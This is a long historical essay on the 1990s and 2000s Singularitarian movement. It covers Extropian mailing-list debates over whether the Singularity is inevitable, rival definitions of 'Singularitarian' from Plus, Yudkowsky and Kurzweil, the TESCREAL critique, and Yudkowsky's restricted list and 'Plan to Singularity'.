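The Singularity might fail to happen for reasons nobody controls. Leitl had been warning since 1996 that growth which looks explosive can flatten out. When Hanson asked him in July 1998 what he meant by "saturation", Leitl explained that a development starts to lag behind the straight line it has followed on a logarithmic plot. If that happened because intelligence is intrinsically hard to improve, enthusiasm would not prevent it. In 2001 Butler considered a similar possibility, that an undiscovered limit on intelligence, comparable to the speed of light, would make change level off. In a later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge imagined elderly nerds in 2040 asking where the Singularity was, after an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which strong AI never arrived.

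The forecaster Theodore Modis also expected the rate of change to slow down, partly because society restrains runaway trends without anyone planning it, as he thought it had with deadly car accidents and overpopulation. He also cited evidence that the number of Internet users had stopped growing "for the time being", but it has since multiplied several times. If he was still right about the restraint, that weakens the activist's position, because people who push harder may provoke more resistance.

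Billy Brown, another subscriber, wrote in a September 1999 message that Leitl quoted that the outcome depended on the nature of intelligence and had "absolutely nothing to do with the decisions we make". If intelligence was too complex for people to understand, he argued, AI would advance slowly and enhanced humans would have a good chance of staying in charge. If people could program it in a comprehensible way, an AI would understand its own workings, improve very fast and leave humanity behind.

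Brown thought the slow future somewhat more likely, but he wanted to join or fund the people building AI to guard against their mistakes in case the fast one turned out to be real. These positions are consistent because he thought that nature determined which future would happen, but that people could still affect how well the fast one went. Burkhead's argument would imply that Brown should do something else.

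Leitl's reply left less room for choice. He expected AI to come from greatly accelerated evolution, and said nobody need worry about getting the initial conditions right, "because these don't matter for the final result". He also called AI a very dangerous thing to build. If both claims are true, good design can't make AI safe, and people can only try to delay or prevent it. Leitl seems to have noticed this, since he suggested that people might need "another Kaczynski", a reference to the Unabomber, who had killed three people in a bombing campaign against modern technology. The next day he explained that he was playing devil's advocate. By then he was also saying that copied human minds might find themselves in an evolutionary race with AIs, and that getting there first could make an enormous difference. So he did think people could influence the future through the order in which technologies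 arrived.

Burkhead had followed his own advice by working on something more private that depended on him, his own mind and body. Days before he put his question to the list, he had told Yudkowsky that he was aiming for "clear thought and perfect health", and that the process didn't have to be a runaway and would "proceed at its own pace". Yudkowsky replied that without a runaway it would take eight centuries of programming to match a human, and that improving people "just takes too damn long". Burkhead expected the change to be well under way by 2050 but to take much longer to finish.

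### The same premise, the opposite conclusion

In *Singularitarian FAQ*, an undated guide for transhumanists, Gordon Worley started from the same premise as Burkhead and concluded that there was a great deal to do. He wrote that Singularitarians see the Singularity as inevitable and so emphasize making it safe "rather than just happening". This inference is sound as far as it goes. If effort can't change whether the Singularity occurs, it is worthwhile only if it affects the event's timing or character, and Worley believed the chances of its going wrong were high at the time.

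But Worley didn't mean "inevitable" literally. He reported that most Singularitarians thought that if the Singularity hadn't happened by 2030, some disaster had probably prevented it, perhaps for good. That position is very close to Yudkowsky's "absolutely contingent". Worley also asked readers who feared the Singularity not to block it and to work on safe versions of AI and nanotechnology instead. He would have had little reason to ask this if he had thought it couldn't be blocked.

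In January 1999 Chris Wolcomb sorted people into four groups, according to whether they thought the Singularity was inevitable and whether they wanted it. Those who thought it inevitable wanted it as soon as possible or as late as possible, and the others wanted it soon or never. Sandberg asked where that left people like him, who didn't believe it was inevitable and had no view on whether they wanted it. He pictured "Uncle Eli's Shop of Technological Determinism", where a customer can choose a Singularity in light, medium or goo, but every history in the shop comes with one.

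Wolcomb's scheme covers whether the Singularity will happen and when, but not what kind of Singularity it would be, which mattered most to Sandberg. Sandberg thought people had turned a complex process, comparable to the industrial revolution, into a single indivisible thing. People can only support or oppose such a thing, or hurry or delay it. Those who lived through the industrial revolution could also argue about factory hours, patents and who owned the machines. Sandberg read Vinge as describing a "swell" that lifts all of society rather than a "spike" in which a few take over, and he thought economics made the swell more likely.

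Yudkowsky thought people would have less room to influence the outcome. In the *Principles* he dismissed the idea that a Singularity might favour some people over others because of their beliefs or talents, since the forces involved would be so large that human differences wouldn't raise "a blip". He had also rejected Leitl's warning that people would have to cross a "sea of turmoil" to get there, because under his plan the transition would be over before anyone had time to panic. If he was right, people could influence the kind of Singularity only through how they built the machine, whereas Sandberg's swell would leave them years to change course.

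### One forecast, three decisions

A calculation with invented numbers can show how people who agree about the future may still disagree about what to do. An activist, a steerer and a sceptic all think there is an 80 percent chance of a Singularity and that, if it comes, there is a 75 percent chance that it will be good. They value a good Singularity at plus 100 million points, a bad one at minus 100 million and none at zero. Each day sooner that it arrives adds 100 points if it is good and subtracts 100 if it is bad. It follows that:

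- raising the chance that it happens by one in a million is worth 75 − 25 = 50 points;
- bringing it one day closer is worth 0.8 × (75 − 25) = 40 points;
- raising the chance that it is good by one in a million is worth 0.8 × 200 = 160 points, because turning a bad outcome into a good one gains 200 million.

Each of them could stay in an ordinary job, which does 60 points' worth of good a year.

| | Year's work considered | Effect on whether | Effect on when | Effect on what kind | Value | Decision |
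|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activist | Writing AI code | 1 in a million likelier | 1 day sooner | None | 50 + 40 = 90 | Writes the code |
| Steerer | Studying an AI's goals | None | 1 day later | 1 in a million likelier to be good | 160 − 40 = 120 | Studies goals |
| Sceptic | Writing AI code | None | 1 hour sooner | None | About 2 | Keeps the job |

The sceptic believes in the Singularity as firmly as the others and doubts only that one more programmer would make a difference. Changing the sceptic's mind would require evidence of how much a year's work achieves, which another graph of computer speeds wouldn't provide.

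The activist is also more exposed to bad news about the outcome. If the chance that a Singularity will be good falls from 75 to 40 percent, the activist's year is worth minus 36 points, since it makes a probable disaster likelier and brings it closer. The steerer's year rises to 176 points, because a delay has become a benefit. Yudkowsky and Clemmensen wanted to hurry, so they needed grounds for thinking the result would be good. (How to weigh the people who die during a delay against any danger that it removes is a separate dispute.)

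### Acting without being able to see ahead

Vinge's event horizon is a problem for these calculations. If nobody can foresee anything beyond the Singularity, the activist has no grounds for the 75 percent, and the steerer can't know that studying an AI's goals will make the outcome better rather than worse. If they treat their ignorance as an even chance of good and bad, with no idea which work would shift it, then neither project is worth anything, and they should keep their jobs like the sceptic.

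Yudkowsky accepted that no one could predict what lay beyond the Singularity, but he still wanted to reach it sooner. He wrote in the *Principles* that beliefs about what came after it shouldn't make much difference to what Singularitarians do. In his view, someone who expected only an economic boom that ended hunger should divide their efforts in about the same way as someone who thought prediction was pointless. This is puzzling, because only the first person has an obvious reason to help.

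Yudkowsky's answer was to appeal to greater intelligence. A Neanderthal could not have followed the arguments people now have about morality, and Yudkowsky thought that he himself would have got everything wrong without what he had learned in the previous five years. He expected at least as many fundamental arguments to remain undiscovered. He concluded that if humanity is too young to know on what grounds it should choose, it can rely only on intelligence, so it should create more. He had already said in 1998 that because he couldn't work out the ultimate good, he would aim at minds better able to work it out, more likely to be influenced by it and better equipped to bring it about.

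This is cleverer than it may look, because a person can have good reason to hand a decision to someone wiser without knowing what they will decide, as patients do when they see a specialist. But patients also have reason to think that the specialist wants them to get better. When Yudkowsky said that superhuman minds would be more likely to be influenced by the good, he was making an important prediction about what lies beyond the horizon. Hanson had questioned the assumed link between intelligence and motivation in July 1998, when he asked another subscriber, "Why do you assume such a strong association between intelligence and motivations?" It seemed to him that greater intelligence hardly changes a creature's main purposes, though it may change its tactics as it learns what its actions lead to. If Hanson was right, a cleverer mind is a better guide only for those who already share its purposes.

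Yudkowsky acknowledged the risk he was taking in 1998, when he wrote that if morality was arbitrary and not a matter of truth, he "could be suicidally wrong". In the revised *Principles*, he still thought superintelligent minds would probably be extremely ethical, but he listed as unknown whether this would mean kindness as people understand it. He also said the invention of Friendly AI had complicated matters.

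In Hanson's discussion, Nick Bostrom had given a better answer to the idea of a prediction horizon by separating what people can predict from what they can picture. He saw no reason why a superintelligence should reject the goals its makers gave it. It might even pursue the goal of turning the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, although he found it hard to imagine why anybody would build one like that. So unless the builders made a serious mistake, the world after the Singularity would depend on their values. People might know that a machine was going to maximise pleasure and have no idea what a universe full of pleasure would look like. Knowing the machine's goal would be enough for anyone hoping to steer the outcome to try to influence who builds it and what goals they give it. But they would also need to know how easy it is to make a serious mistake, which Bostrom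 didn't estimate.

Leitl distrusted all planning of this kind. In July 1998 Hanson had argued to him that people knew more about the year 2098 than their ancestors had known in 1898 about theirs, and would probably know still more in ten years, so there was no point beyond which they knew nothing. Leitl answered that it was dangerous to believe in useful forecasts across decades of dramatic growth, because they create the illusion that "I can engineer my future strategies sensibly". His own rule was to assume the worst whenever his survival was at stake, so he wanted to fund better ways of preserving brains. But that plan also depended on a forecast, since the money would be wasted unless somebody could one day revive or copy a preserved brain. Bostrom later argued in *The Future of Humanity* that predictions about technology are notoriously unreliable, but that planners cannot do without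 them altogether.

In his reply to Wolcomb, Sandberg blamed the state of the debate on a mixture of three beliefs: that something enormous will happen in our lifetime, that it *must* happen, and that it will involve the technologies transhumanists like. People who held all three tended to dismiss counterarguments on the grounds that nothing anyone works out now will apply to superintelligent beings. He thought the mailing list's shortage of social science expertise made matters worse. He wanted people to study possible futures in detail without treating the most dramatic one as inevitable, since "we might actually change the future" by analysing a trend and then working against it.

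In Hanson's discussion, Mitchell Porter had proposed collecting every scenario, including those with no Singularity, and listing the assumptions on which they differed. Each assumption would become one axis of a table, and an empty cell would mark a possibility nobody had yet thought through. The table wouldn't show how probable each scenario was, but using it would have forced Burkhead's correspondents to say which of their assumptions made the Singularity inevitable.

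Wolcomb had threatened to found an Anti-Singularity Party to stop anyone from building seed AI, and said he would "fight tyranny with tyranny". Sandberg disliked the use of force and suggested that people might instead enhance themselves enough to resist any superhuman mind that tried to absorb them. Whether they could depends on how a mind's power grows with its size and resources, a question Sandberg thought deserved a good analysis. If a mind with ten times the resources is only slightly more capable, many enhanced people could hold out against a large one and have time to bargain over what kind of future they wanted. If it is overwhelmingly more capable, the first to get ahead might decide the future for everyone. Sandberg wrote that nobody on the list had any clue which was true.

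## Who counts as a Singularitarian: believer, activist or informed observer

Burkhead, Wolcomb and Sandberg all took the Singularity seriously enough to argue about it, but none of them was trying to build a superhuman mind. Whether they were Singularitarians depends on the definition. Some people have applied the word to anyone who expects a Singularity, and others only to those who work for one. The inventor Ray Kurzweil applied it to those who have thought about what the Singularity means for their own lives. People who chose a definition were also deciding what to ask of someone who had read Vinge and believed him.

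### From believer to activist

Mark Plus, an Extropian, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991, the same year he coined "evoluture" for an organism that evolved, as opposed to a creature. When More (2001) updated the Extropians' glossary in December 2001, he kept "evoluture" but had not yet added "singularitarian", which he called one of the obvious terms still missing.

Two versions of the early definition survive. *Lexicon of Terms*, a copy of a later Extropian glossary, gives Plus's meaning as "one who believes the concept of a Singularity". In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky quoted a definition that he said was not his own, without naming its author, on which a Singularitarian "advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity". The version he quoted may be closer to what Plus wrote, because the glossary entry cites the *Principles* and so dates from 2000 or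 later. Only the second definition requires a Singularitarian to persuade others, and neither requires them to think that the Singularity would be good or to do anything to bring it about.

Yudkowsky wanted a name for people who would act. In a later remark quoted in an Alignment Forum entry, he recalled that Plus "didn't do much with" the word "Singularitarian". When Yudkowsky decided to build a movement, he asked Plus for ownership of the word, and Plus agreed. Yudkowsky then defined it "to involve activism", though Plus couldn't stop other people from using it in the old sense.

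The Extropians already had a term that described people by what they do. In More's glossary, a "transhuman" is someone "actively preparing for becoming posthuman" who takes every current option for self-enhancement. Yudkowsky's Singularitarian works instead on an event that will happen to everybody.

### The Singularitarian Principles

Yudkowsky issued the *Principles* on 1 January 2000 and revised them in April 2001. He predicted that the last few years before the Singularity would be "a madhouse," with everyone who took it seriously trying to affect it, and he asked who would count as a Singularitarian then. In a draft he had tried to make every principle a strict test that would work even for an AI, but he had to add so many qualifications that most of them became dull. He kept four as parts of the definition: Singularity, Activism, Ultratechnology and Globalism. He offered the other five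 as descriptions of most Singularitarians.

He defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence by technology and who "works to that end". Under the principle called Singularity, people can disagree about what the event will be like. He even included people who used the word to mean drastic change from accelerating technology rather than from superhuman minds, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires people to want such minds.

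Under the principle of Activism, Yudkowsky redefined both parts of "Singularitarian". The ending "-arian" would now mean an active advocate rather than a believer, and "Singularity" would mean the event rather than the idea. The principle is 25 percent true of someone who helps when an opportunity turns up, 50 percent true of someone who looks for opportunities, and 80 percent true of someone who plans and creates them. The percentages are degrees of truth, as in calling someone fairly tall, and don't measure hours worked or chances of success. Yudkowsky set no minimum for counting as a Singularitarian, but he wrote that helping whenever an opportunity came along wasn't enough, so the minimum is presumably above 25 percent.

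He then softened the scale. Because what people manage to do depends on their talents and on what needs doing, he said the scale measured the will and dedication that usually lead to activity. Many Singularitarians were less active than they would like, and for the moment their activism "may consist simply of waiting for something to do". This was realistic, since the movement had few jobs to offer, but it let back in the people Rogers had complained about in 1996, because someone waiting for useful work looks just like someone waiting for the Singularity to take care of everything.

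Ultratechnology requires the Singularity to be a natural event that people trigger with technology. Yudkowsky distinguished technology from magic by whether someone presses a button or chants a spell. A brilliant new philosophy wouldn't count as greater-than-human intelligence, because it involves no better hardware. He expected "a lot of loonies" to turn up if the movement went public, and he wanted to be able to call them posers.

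The principle of globalism requires a Singularitarian to want a Singularity for humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky compared the word with "libertarian", since a person who wants liberty only for himself might as well support a dictatorship. Motives don't matter, so somebody can be in it "for the godhood" as long as he believes that godhood is available to everyone else too.

Two of the descriptive principles are Solidarity, which holds that all humanity has a common interest in a Singularity, and Nonsuppression, which holds that banning dangerous technologies is foolish. Intelligence means valuing clear thinking above any ideology, including Singularitarianism. Independence means that a Singularitarian would carry on alone if all the others died. If Alice gives Bob a million dollars for his plan and he hires Carol to carry it out, none of them owes the others gratitude or obedience, because each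 is using the others to reach the same goal.

The fifth, Apotheosis, is the hope of endless growth for every human being, and it includes Yudkowsky's own motive. He wrote that 150,000 people die every day, and that he could look any starving beggar or abused child in the eye because he was working to end all such suffering permanently. This belief is a strong motive to act. But his clear conscience depended on the plan having a fair chance of success, and a person who felt the same way could walk past a beggar he could have fed that afternoon.

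### The quarrel over the name

In September 2000, members of the Extropian list discussed a shorter name for Singularitarians. Yudkowsky reported that the Singularitarians had discussed this on their own list, where John Smart, a teacher in Los Angeles, had asked for a formal vote between "Singularitarians" and "Singularians". John Grigg proposed "Eliezerarians", with a winking emoticon.

Yudkowsky answered, "Wash out your mouth with soap, Grigg! This is not a cult." He said that he had no authority over any other Singularitarian, and that if people cared what he thought, it was only because "we're walking in the same direction". He told Grigg to read the principle of Independence. He then replied to the Australian writer Damien Broderick, who had suggested the name "Vernans", after Vernor Vinge. Yudkowsky wrote that Singularitarians cared about the physical event, not who had invented or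 promoted the idea. He said he would go out "with last week's dishwater" if his own "sacred words" turned out to be wrong.

These are good things for the head of a movement to say, but whether a movement is a cult depends on how its members behave, and Yudkowsky could answer only for himself. He also had more influence than he admitted. He had obtained the word "Singularitarian", redefined it and written the *Principles*, which he said were meant partly "to shape Singularitarians by shaping the meme". He cited independence in his defence, but called it "a potential rather than an actuality". He did, however, treat the *Principles* as open to criticism and correction. In October 2000 Elaine Walker told the Extropians that she preferred an older version of their principles, which she found easy "to remember and to chant". Yudkowsky asked her opinion of his own, looked through them again and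 said that they needed revision.

Yudkowsky defended the long name by pointing out that people who work with maths call themselves mathematicians and people who work in libraries call themselves librarians. Broderick replied that people who build superintelligent machines already had names, such as AI theorist or AI engineer, and kept them even if they suspected that their work might lead to a singularity. J. R. Molloy, whose own suggestion was "Singulariters", noted that Karl Marx had worked in a library without calling himself a librarian. A later reply quotes Molloy as adding that Marx "started a cult".

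Broderick had the better argument, because Yudkowsky's two comparisons were incompatible. He compared a Singularitarian to a librarian, who can do the job without any opinion about whether libraries are good, but in the *Principles* he compared one to a libertarian, who has a cause. "Singularitarian" was plainly the name of a cause, and this worried the artist Natasha Vita-More. On 3 September she asked the list whether the Singularity Institute meant to do research or to "exercise a belief system", and whether such a label would take something away from what could be an enormous field of study.

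"Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence," Yudkowsky replied. He thought that people should analyse a question to decide what to do, not to "impress the world" with a show of doubt. He said that the Institute had refined its analysis until it knew that building a superintelligence was significantly more promising than anything else it could do. People do have to stop analysing at some point in order to act, but the Institute was less than two months old, and by the following April Yudkowsky was writing that Friendly AI had made things "a bit more complicated". Brian Atkins, a director of the Institute, added that somebody else, meaning John Smart, was looking after the "other stuff", including conferences, research and spreading the idea.

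The revised *Principles* of 2001 still used "Singularitarian", as did Worley's FAQ, so the shorter names didn't catch on.

### Watchers and readers

Smart called the people he wanted to reach "Singularity Watchers". A Watcher, he wrote on his website, is "not necessarily convinced (or happy!)" that the Singularity will happen, but doesn't want its social effects to come as a surprise. Watchers could join one of three mailing lists, the busiest of which was expected to send ten to forty emails a year. Smart told them to buy Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, preferably with the audio tape, and to invest in the industries he expected to grow exponentially until the Singularity. He hoped they would help manage the transition as morally as possible.

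"Get out your surfboards," Smart advised. Surfers can prepare for a wave and ride it well, but they don't make it. He was much more convinced than he required his readers to be, since he wrote that the growth of information processing must always keep accelerating. If he was right, nobody needed to work for a Singularity, and watching was the sensible response.

Kurzweil gave his own definition in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which has a chapter called "Ich bin ein Singularitarian". By "Singularity" he meant a future period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. A Singularitarian was anyone who understands this and "has reflected on its implications for his or her own life". After reflecting, such a person might change careers, save more for a long old age, or decide to change nothing. The word "understands" also implies agreement. Hanson had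 studied the idea more closely than most people who believed in it, but Kurzweil's wording has no obvious place for someone who understands the argument and thinks it fails.

### Five hard cases

The easiest way to compare the definitions is to apply them to people who fit them badly. One of the five people below wants to be the only person whose mind is ever copied into a computer, or "uploaded".

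| Person | Plus: believes in the idea | Yudkowsky: wants the event and works for it | Kurzweil: understands it and has reflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forecaster who never acts | Yes | No | Yes |
| An AI researcher who doesn't believe in it | No | No | No |
| A religious believer who helps to build the machine | Yes | Yes, if the religion stays out of the engineering | Yes |
| Someone who wants to be the only person uploaded | Yes | No | Yes |
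| Someone who works to prevent it | Yes | No | Yes |

Plus and Kurzweil give the same answer every time. Kurzweil's bestseller therefore largely undid the change that Yudkowsky had made.

Worley wrote that a person can think the Singularity will occur without being a Singularitarian. But a forecast can also recruit activists. Yudkowsky first met the word "Singularity" in a paragraph of Vinge's *True Names and Other Dangers*, so that paragraph did more for the cause than most activists would. Yudkowsky once summarised his definition of a Singularitarian as "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". Read literally, this includes anybody whose writing recruits an activist, even by accident. His fuller definition avoids this problem because it depends on what a person is working for.

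An AI researcher who doesn't believe in the Singularity fails all three tests, yet may do more to cause it than anyone who passes. Yudkowsky didn't mind, because he thought the Singularity belonged to humanity and anyone could help. He used "Singularitarian" for people who want the Singularity, and they may be quite different from the people who cause it. Counting Singularitarians would therefore be a poor way to estimate how soon it will happen.

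Yudkowsky had more trouble with religious believers. He didn't object to people who thought a superhuman machine would set off Armageddon, as long as they kept the terms "Singularity" and "Armageddon" separate, mentioned the belief at most once and didn't let it affect the engineering. Anyone who wanted Armageddon, he thought, should use the name "Armageddonist". The rule about engineering is sensible but hard to keep, because what people believe about the outcome affects which precautions they take. A builder who trusts God to make the machine kind has less reason to design it carefully. Yudkowsky also had less reason to be careful in 1996, when he was sure that any sufficiently intelligent mind would be ethical.

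He called someone who hoped to be the only person uploaded a "posthumanist". Hughes suspected that such people were common. In a paper that Yudkowsky answered in January 2002, Hughes portrayed the Extropians as thinking that each person's best insurance was to work alone on becoming posthuman. Yudkowsky could think of only two people who had expressed such views, one of them a subscriber named D. den Otter. He added that such people are soon marginalized because they profess no interest in group action. But he was relying on memory, and anyone who really planned to leave humanity behind had good reason not to tell the list.

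Under the principle of globalism, a Singularitarian must share humanity's fate, whatever it is. Oddly, this means that someone who expects the machine to exterminate humanity, and works for it anyway, can be a Singularitarian if he expects it to exterminate him too, while someone who would upload himself and leave everyone else to carry on as before can't. Most people would presumably feel safer with the second person, but Yudkowsky openly accepted that the first could qualify.

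Wolcomb, who had threatened to found an Anti-Singularity Party, is an example of someone who works to prevent the Singularity. He believed in it and had reflected on its implications for his own life more seriously than many enthusiasts, so he meets the definitions of both Plus and Kurzweil. The advocate's version of the early definition might also cover him, because a public campaign against the Singularity would spread the idea that it was coming. Only Yudkowsky's definition excludes him, though it leaves room for a partial opponent, since a Singularitarian may advocate "only a particular kind of Singularity". Someone who wanted to stop a careless project so that a careful one could finish first could reasonably be called a Singularitarian.

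### How the word has fared

Yudkowsky's meaning never displaced the older one. In December 2001 the Extropian Robert Bradbury objected when others called him a Singularitarian, which he took to mean a person who values faster change and doesn't care about preserving "old" information. Yudkowsky replied that he had never heard that definition. He said the two common ones were someone who expects a Singularity and someone who acts to bring one about. In his view, Singularitarians shared the belief that they "ought to be doing something about the Singularity". They didn't have to agree on what to do afterwards, and a person who planned to spend the next million years waterskiing could still contribute. This test is looser than the one in the *Principles*, because people often believe they ought to do something without doing it.

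A month later, the two meanings led Yudkowsky and Hughes to talk past each other. Hughes had written that libertarians liked the Singularity because, like the Second Coming, it "does not require any specific collective action". Yudkowsky asked, "What are we doing here at the Singularity Institute, knitting sweaters?" Hughes's description suits people who merely expect a Singularity, while Yudkowsky was answering for those trying to build one, so each could have been right about his own group.

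The futurist Michael Anissimov wanted "Singularitarian" to cover only those who advocate developing superintelligence, excluding people who look forward to fast technical progress in general, whom Yudkowsky's preface had included. By 2013, however, some people were using the word for anyone who predicts a Singularity, according to steven0461, Trenor and Sotala in *Singularitarianism*, an entry last updated that year. Yudkowsky had suggested, perhaps as a joke, that those who kept to the original activism call themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

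The word "Singularity" was also becoming vaguer. Singularity University, which opened in 2009 to teach people about fast-changing technology, mostly dealt with the next generation of gadgets, which Yudkowsky called "technoyay". In *The Singularity Wars*, Joshua Fox wrote that he had heard its graduates say "I was at Singularity last week", and concluded that it was time to stop using the word. In August 2014 Slate's *Singularity, transhumanism, humanity+* reported that few people were willing to call themselves Singularitarians.

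In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL, in which the S stands for Singularitarianism. The other letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, cosmism, the rationalist community's ideology, effective altruism (a movement to do as much good as possible) and longtermism (a concern for the very long-term future). Gebru and Torres argue that these seven ideologies overlap, descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and let their supporters justify expensive or harmful projects by appealing to the threat of human extinction. They use "TESCREALists" for people who seem to them to endorse one or more of the seven.

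This label differs from every earlier definition of "Singularitarian" because an outsider decides who qualifies. It covers both people who want AI as soon as possible and people who think it will probably kill everyone. In June 1999 Yudkowsky had expected the general public to group opposing views together in a similar way. He said that he and Hanson stood at opposite ends of the Extropian list, but that an average person would notice very little difference between them because both were talking about gigantic upheavals.

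People were still arguing about the acronym TESCREAL in 2026. The philosopher Seth Lazar called it "highly polemical", and Torres answered that this was "in the eye of the beholder". Hughes had once described the Singularitarians as a millennialist sect, but he and Eli Sennesh have argued that TESCREAL lumps together philosophies whose tenets exclude one another. The objection is fair for the S (Singularitarianism) alone. Plus's believer, Yudkowsky's activist and Kurzweil's thoughtful reader all count as Singularitarians, and showing that one of them is dangerous does not show that the other two are.

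## Organising to cause the Singularity: the restricted list and the Plan

Nine months before he published his definition of a Singularitarian, Yudkowsky set up a mailing list for people who would fit that definition. He announced the list to the Extropians on 5 April 1999 and opened it on 11 April. Members would pool advice, contacts and money to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". Less than sixteen months later, the campaign had a written plan and an institute.

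### The list

Yudkowsky admired the Extropian list, which he called the parent of the new one. But he kept hearing complaints that its subscribers said too little about what to do now, that none of the people talking had the resources to do anything, and that there were too many poor posts.

The first complaint was fair. In April 1998 someone who had joined a few months earlier remarked that very few messages dealt with the short term, and wanted to take "more of an activist's position". Dan Fabulich replied with a long extract from the FAQ about vitamins, low-calorie diets and cryonics. Most of it was advice on living long enough to see the future, and it offered little to anyone who wanted to change it.

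Yudkowsky dealt with the other two complaints by controlling who could join. He would admit people who had "time, brains, influence, or money", by standards he called "sensitive to supply and demand" rather than independent or "fair". He thought Singularitarians had plenty of brains but not much money, so he would let in "any random millionaire" who might be interested. Enthusiasts without money had to spell and reason properly and stay on topic. Applicants could send a proposed first post, a link showing why Yudkowsky should beg them to join, or an account of their skills and the names of people who would vouch for them. His "nightmare scenario" was that "enthusiastic idiots" would arrive first and argue with everything until the real Singularitarians left.

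Four days later, in *Singularitarians policy*, Yudkowsky (1999) answered questions from the Extropians, one of whom had asked whether the list was only for rich people. He said it was also for volunteers, writers, students and researchers, and that members never had to post. But he would turn away the merely curious, because members would share their business ideas less freely in front of them, and he thought this would outweigh any help the curious might give. He suggested sending outsiders a weekly summary without names or proprietary ideas.

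The charter's list of subject tags for messages shows what Yudkowsky hoped people would discuss. Members could propose companies, offer web space, ask where to get a brain scan, or report how an interviewer had reacted to the Singularity. They could post articles on general strategy, but the rules allowed one response and one answer from the author. Anyone who wanted to continue had to write a counter-article of equal quality and wait a week. Members could also hold votes, and needed at least 80 percent support before publicly stating what "Singularitarians believe".

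He banned four kinds of discussion:

- whether a future is desirable in principle;
- techniques of personal improvement;
- philosophy, ethics and morality;
- any question that doesn't reflect an immediate choice in achieving a reachable goal.

A member could "briefly" cite an ethical principle to oppose a specific proposal for immediate action, or recommend popularising a moral principle. Everything else belonged on the Extropian list. The new list's rules would have excluded Burkhead's question about why he should work on something inevitable, which Dan Clemmensen and others were debating in the same thread as the announcement.

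### What a group loses by not discussing its aim

Most working groups have a rule like this, even if it is unwritten. A committee building a hospital would make little progress if it debated at every meeting whether hospitals are good. Yudkowsky called the banned questions "entirely legitimate" and continued to argue about them among the Extropians.

A committee planning a hospital answers to people who decided they wanted one and can change their minds after seeing the drawings. But outsiders could not see the Singularitarians' plans, because list members had to treat every message as semi-confidential unless its author had marked it public. Extropians who doubted the aim would not know a plan's details, and members who knew the details could raise moral objections only briefly, so neither group's list was a good place for a long argument about whether a particular plan was wrong.

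The rule also affected who would join. People who weren't sure they wanted a Singularity had little reason to apply, so 80 percent support on the new list would mean much less than 80 percent among the Extropians.

The most serious difficulty is that the aim and the means are hard to separate when the thing being built will have aims of its own. Choosing goals for a superhuman machine is a moral question as well as a programming problem. Under the charter, members could discuss it once somebody had to write that part of the program, but the discussion would have been more useful earlier, while they were deciding whether to hurry. According to MIRI, the institute that grew out of this campaign, Yudkowsky realised only between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such a machine with human values would be a problem.

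A less restricted list might not have helped. Damien Sullivan had raised the problem at length among the Extropians in 1996, where he could discuss it freely, and Yudkowsky had not changed his mind. Still, if a group bans discussion of a question, it has to rely on its leader to notice when the answer has changed.

### From the list to the Plan

On 28 April 1999, Yudkowsky wrote in his notes that he might be able to "map out the full Path to the Singularity". By 27 June he had begun writing. That day he told the Extropians that "the futurist sees possibilities and a Singularitarian sees goals", and that this seemed to him the only difference between them.

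On 1 September, Yudkowsky (1999) asked in *History of ExI and Foresight?* how the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, had found their first members and money. He added that nobody should take his question as a promise. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the Singularitarians first heard of the plan on 17 September, when he was calling it "Creating the Singularity". Yudkowsky (2000) made the finished document public on 1 January 2000 in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*. It was 403 kilobytes, about the length of a book. John Grigg called it a magnum opus, and Yudkowsky approved of the term.

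### A deadline and not a forecast

Yudkowsky described the Plan as an "interventionist timeline", by which he meant that he was explaining how to change the future and not predicting it. He called this skill "navigation". A navigator lists the futures that could happen, then asks how each available action would change their probabilities:

value of an action = the sum, over all futures, of (probability of the future if one takes the action) × (value of that future).

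In Yudkowsky's example, one action has a 30 percent chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50 percent chance of leading to a Singularity. Another has a 20 percent chance of leading to war and a 45 percent chance of leading to a Singularity. If a Singularity is worth 100 points, war minus 100 and any other outcome zero, the first action scores 20 and the second 25, so the second is better even though it makes a Singularity less likely. Yudkowsky admitted that he had never done the arithmetic for a real decision, and thought it was enough to get the quantities right to within a factor of ten. He said navigation was the wrong tool if the answer depended on small differences.

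To choose a target date, he first estimated when each technology would arrive at the current rate of progress, with no special effort and no help from the other technologies. These forecasts put nanotechnology at 2010, AI at 2020 and the copying of human minds into computers at 2040. Because he wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnological weapons, he set its target at 2010 as well. (Whether this was a good reason to hurry is a separate question.)

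Critics who thought an AI by 2010 wildly unlikely were not contradicting Yudkowsky, who had said much the same. His 2010 date was a deadline, which would be wrong only if nothing terrible would happen to people who missed it. If AI arrived in 2030, that would disprove a forecast of 2010 but not the deadline. Someone who learns that intelligence is harder to program than he thought should therefore postpone his forecast but keep the deadline.

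He didn't explicitly say why 2005 would be better, but his estimates for nanotechnology suggest the reason. He had given it a 65 percent chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015, with a 50 percent chance by 2012, and had since moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier. If all the dates move two years earlier, and the remaining 35 percent is split equally between dates before and after the range, an AI finished in 2005 has about an 82 percent chance of arriving before nanotechnology, and one finished in 2010 has a 50 percent chance.

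This meant fitting twenty years of expected progress in AI into ten years, or preferably five. Yudkowsky thought it was possible because software development is fairly easy to speed up with more money and people. He ruled out copying minds because it would have required forty years of progress in the same time, with equipment that is much harder to develop quickly.

He also planned for missing the deadline. He wanted somebody to design survival stations in space before nanotechnology arrived, so that part of humanity could outlast a war. He also suggested designing a crude seed AI in advance, which would make up for its stupidity by using the enormous computers nanotechnology would provide. In case of a nuclear war, he suggested storing what people knew about AI where it might survive, perhaps in Australia.

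All of this depended on the forecast for nanotechnology, which was wrong. Yudkowsky had based his deadline on that forecast, although by his own account he was no expert in the field.

### The route

Yudkowsky worked out the Plan backwards, so he thought of its first steps last. He had described a seed AI in *Coding a Transhuman AI* in 1998, and then asked what would make such an AI easier to build.

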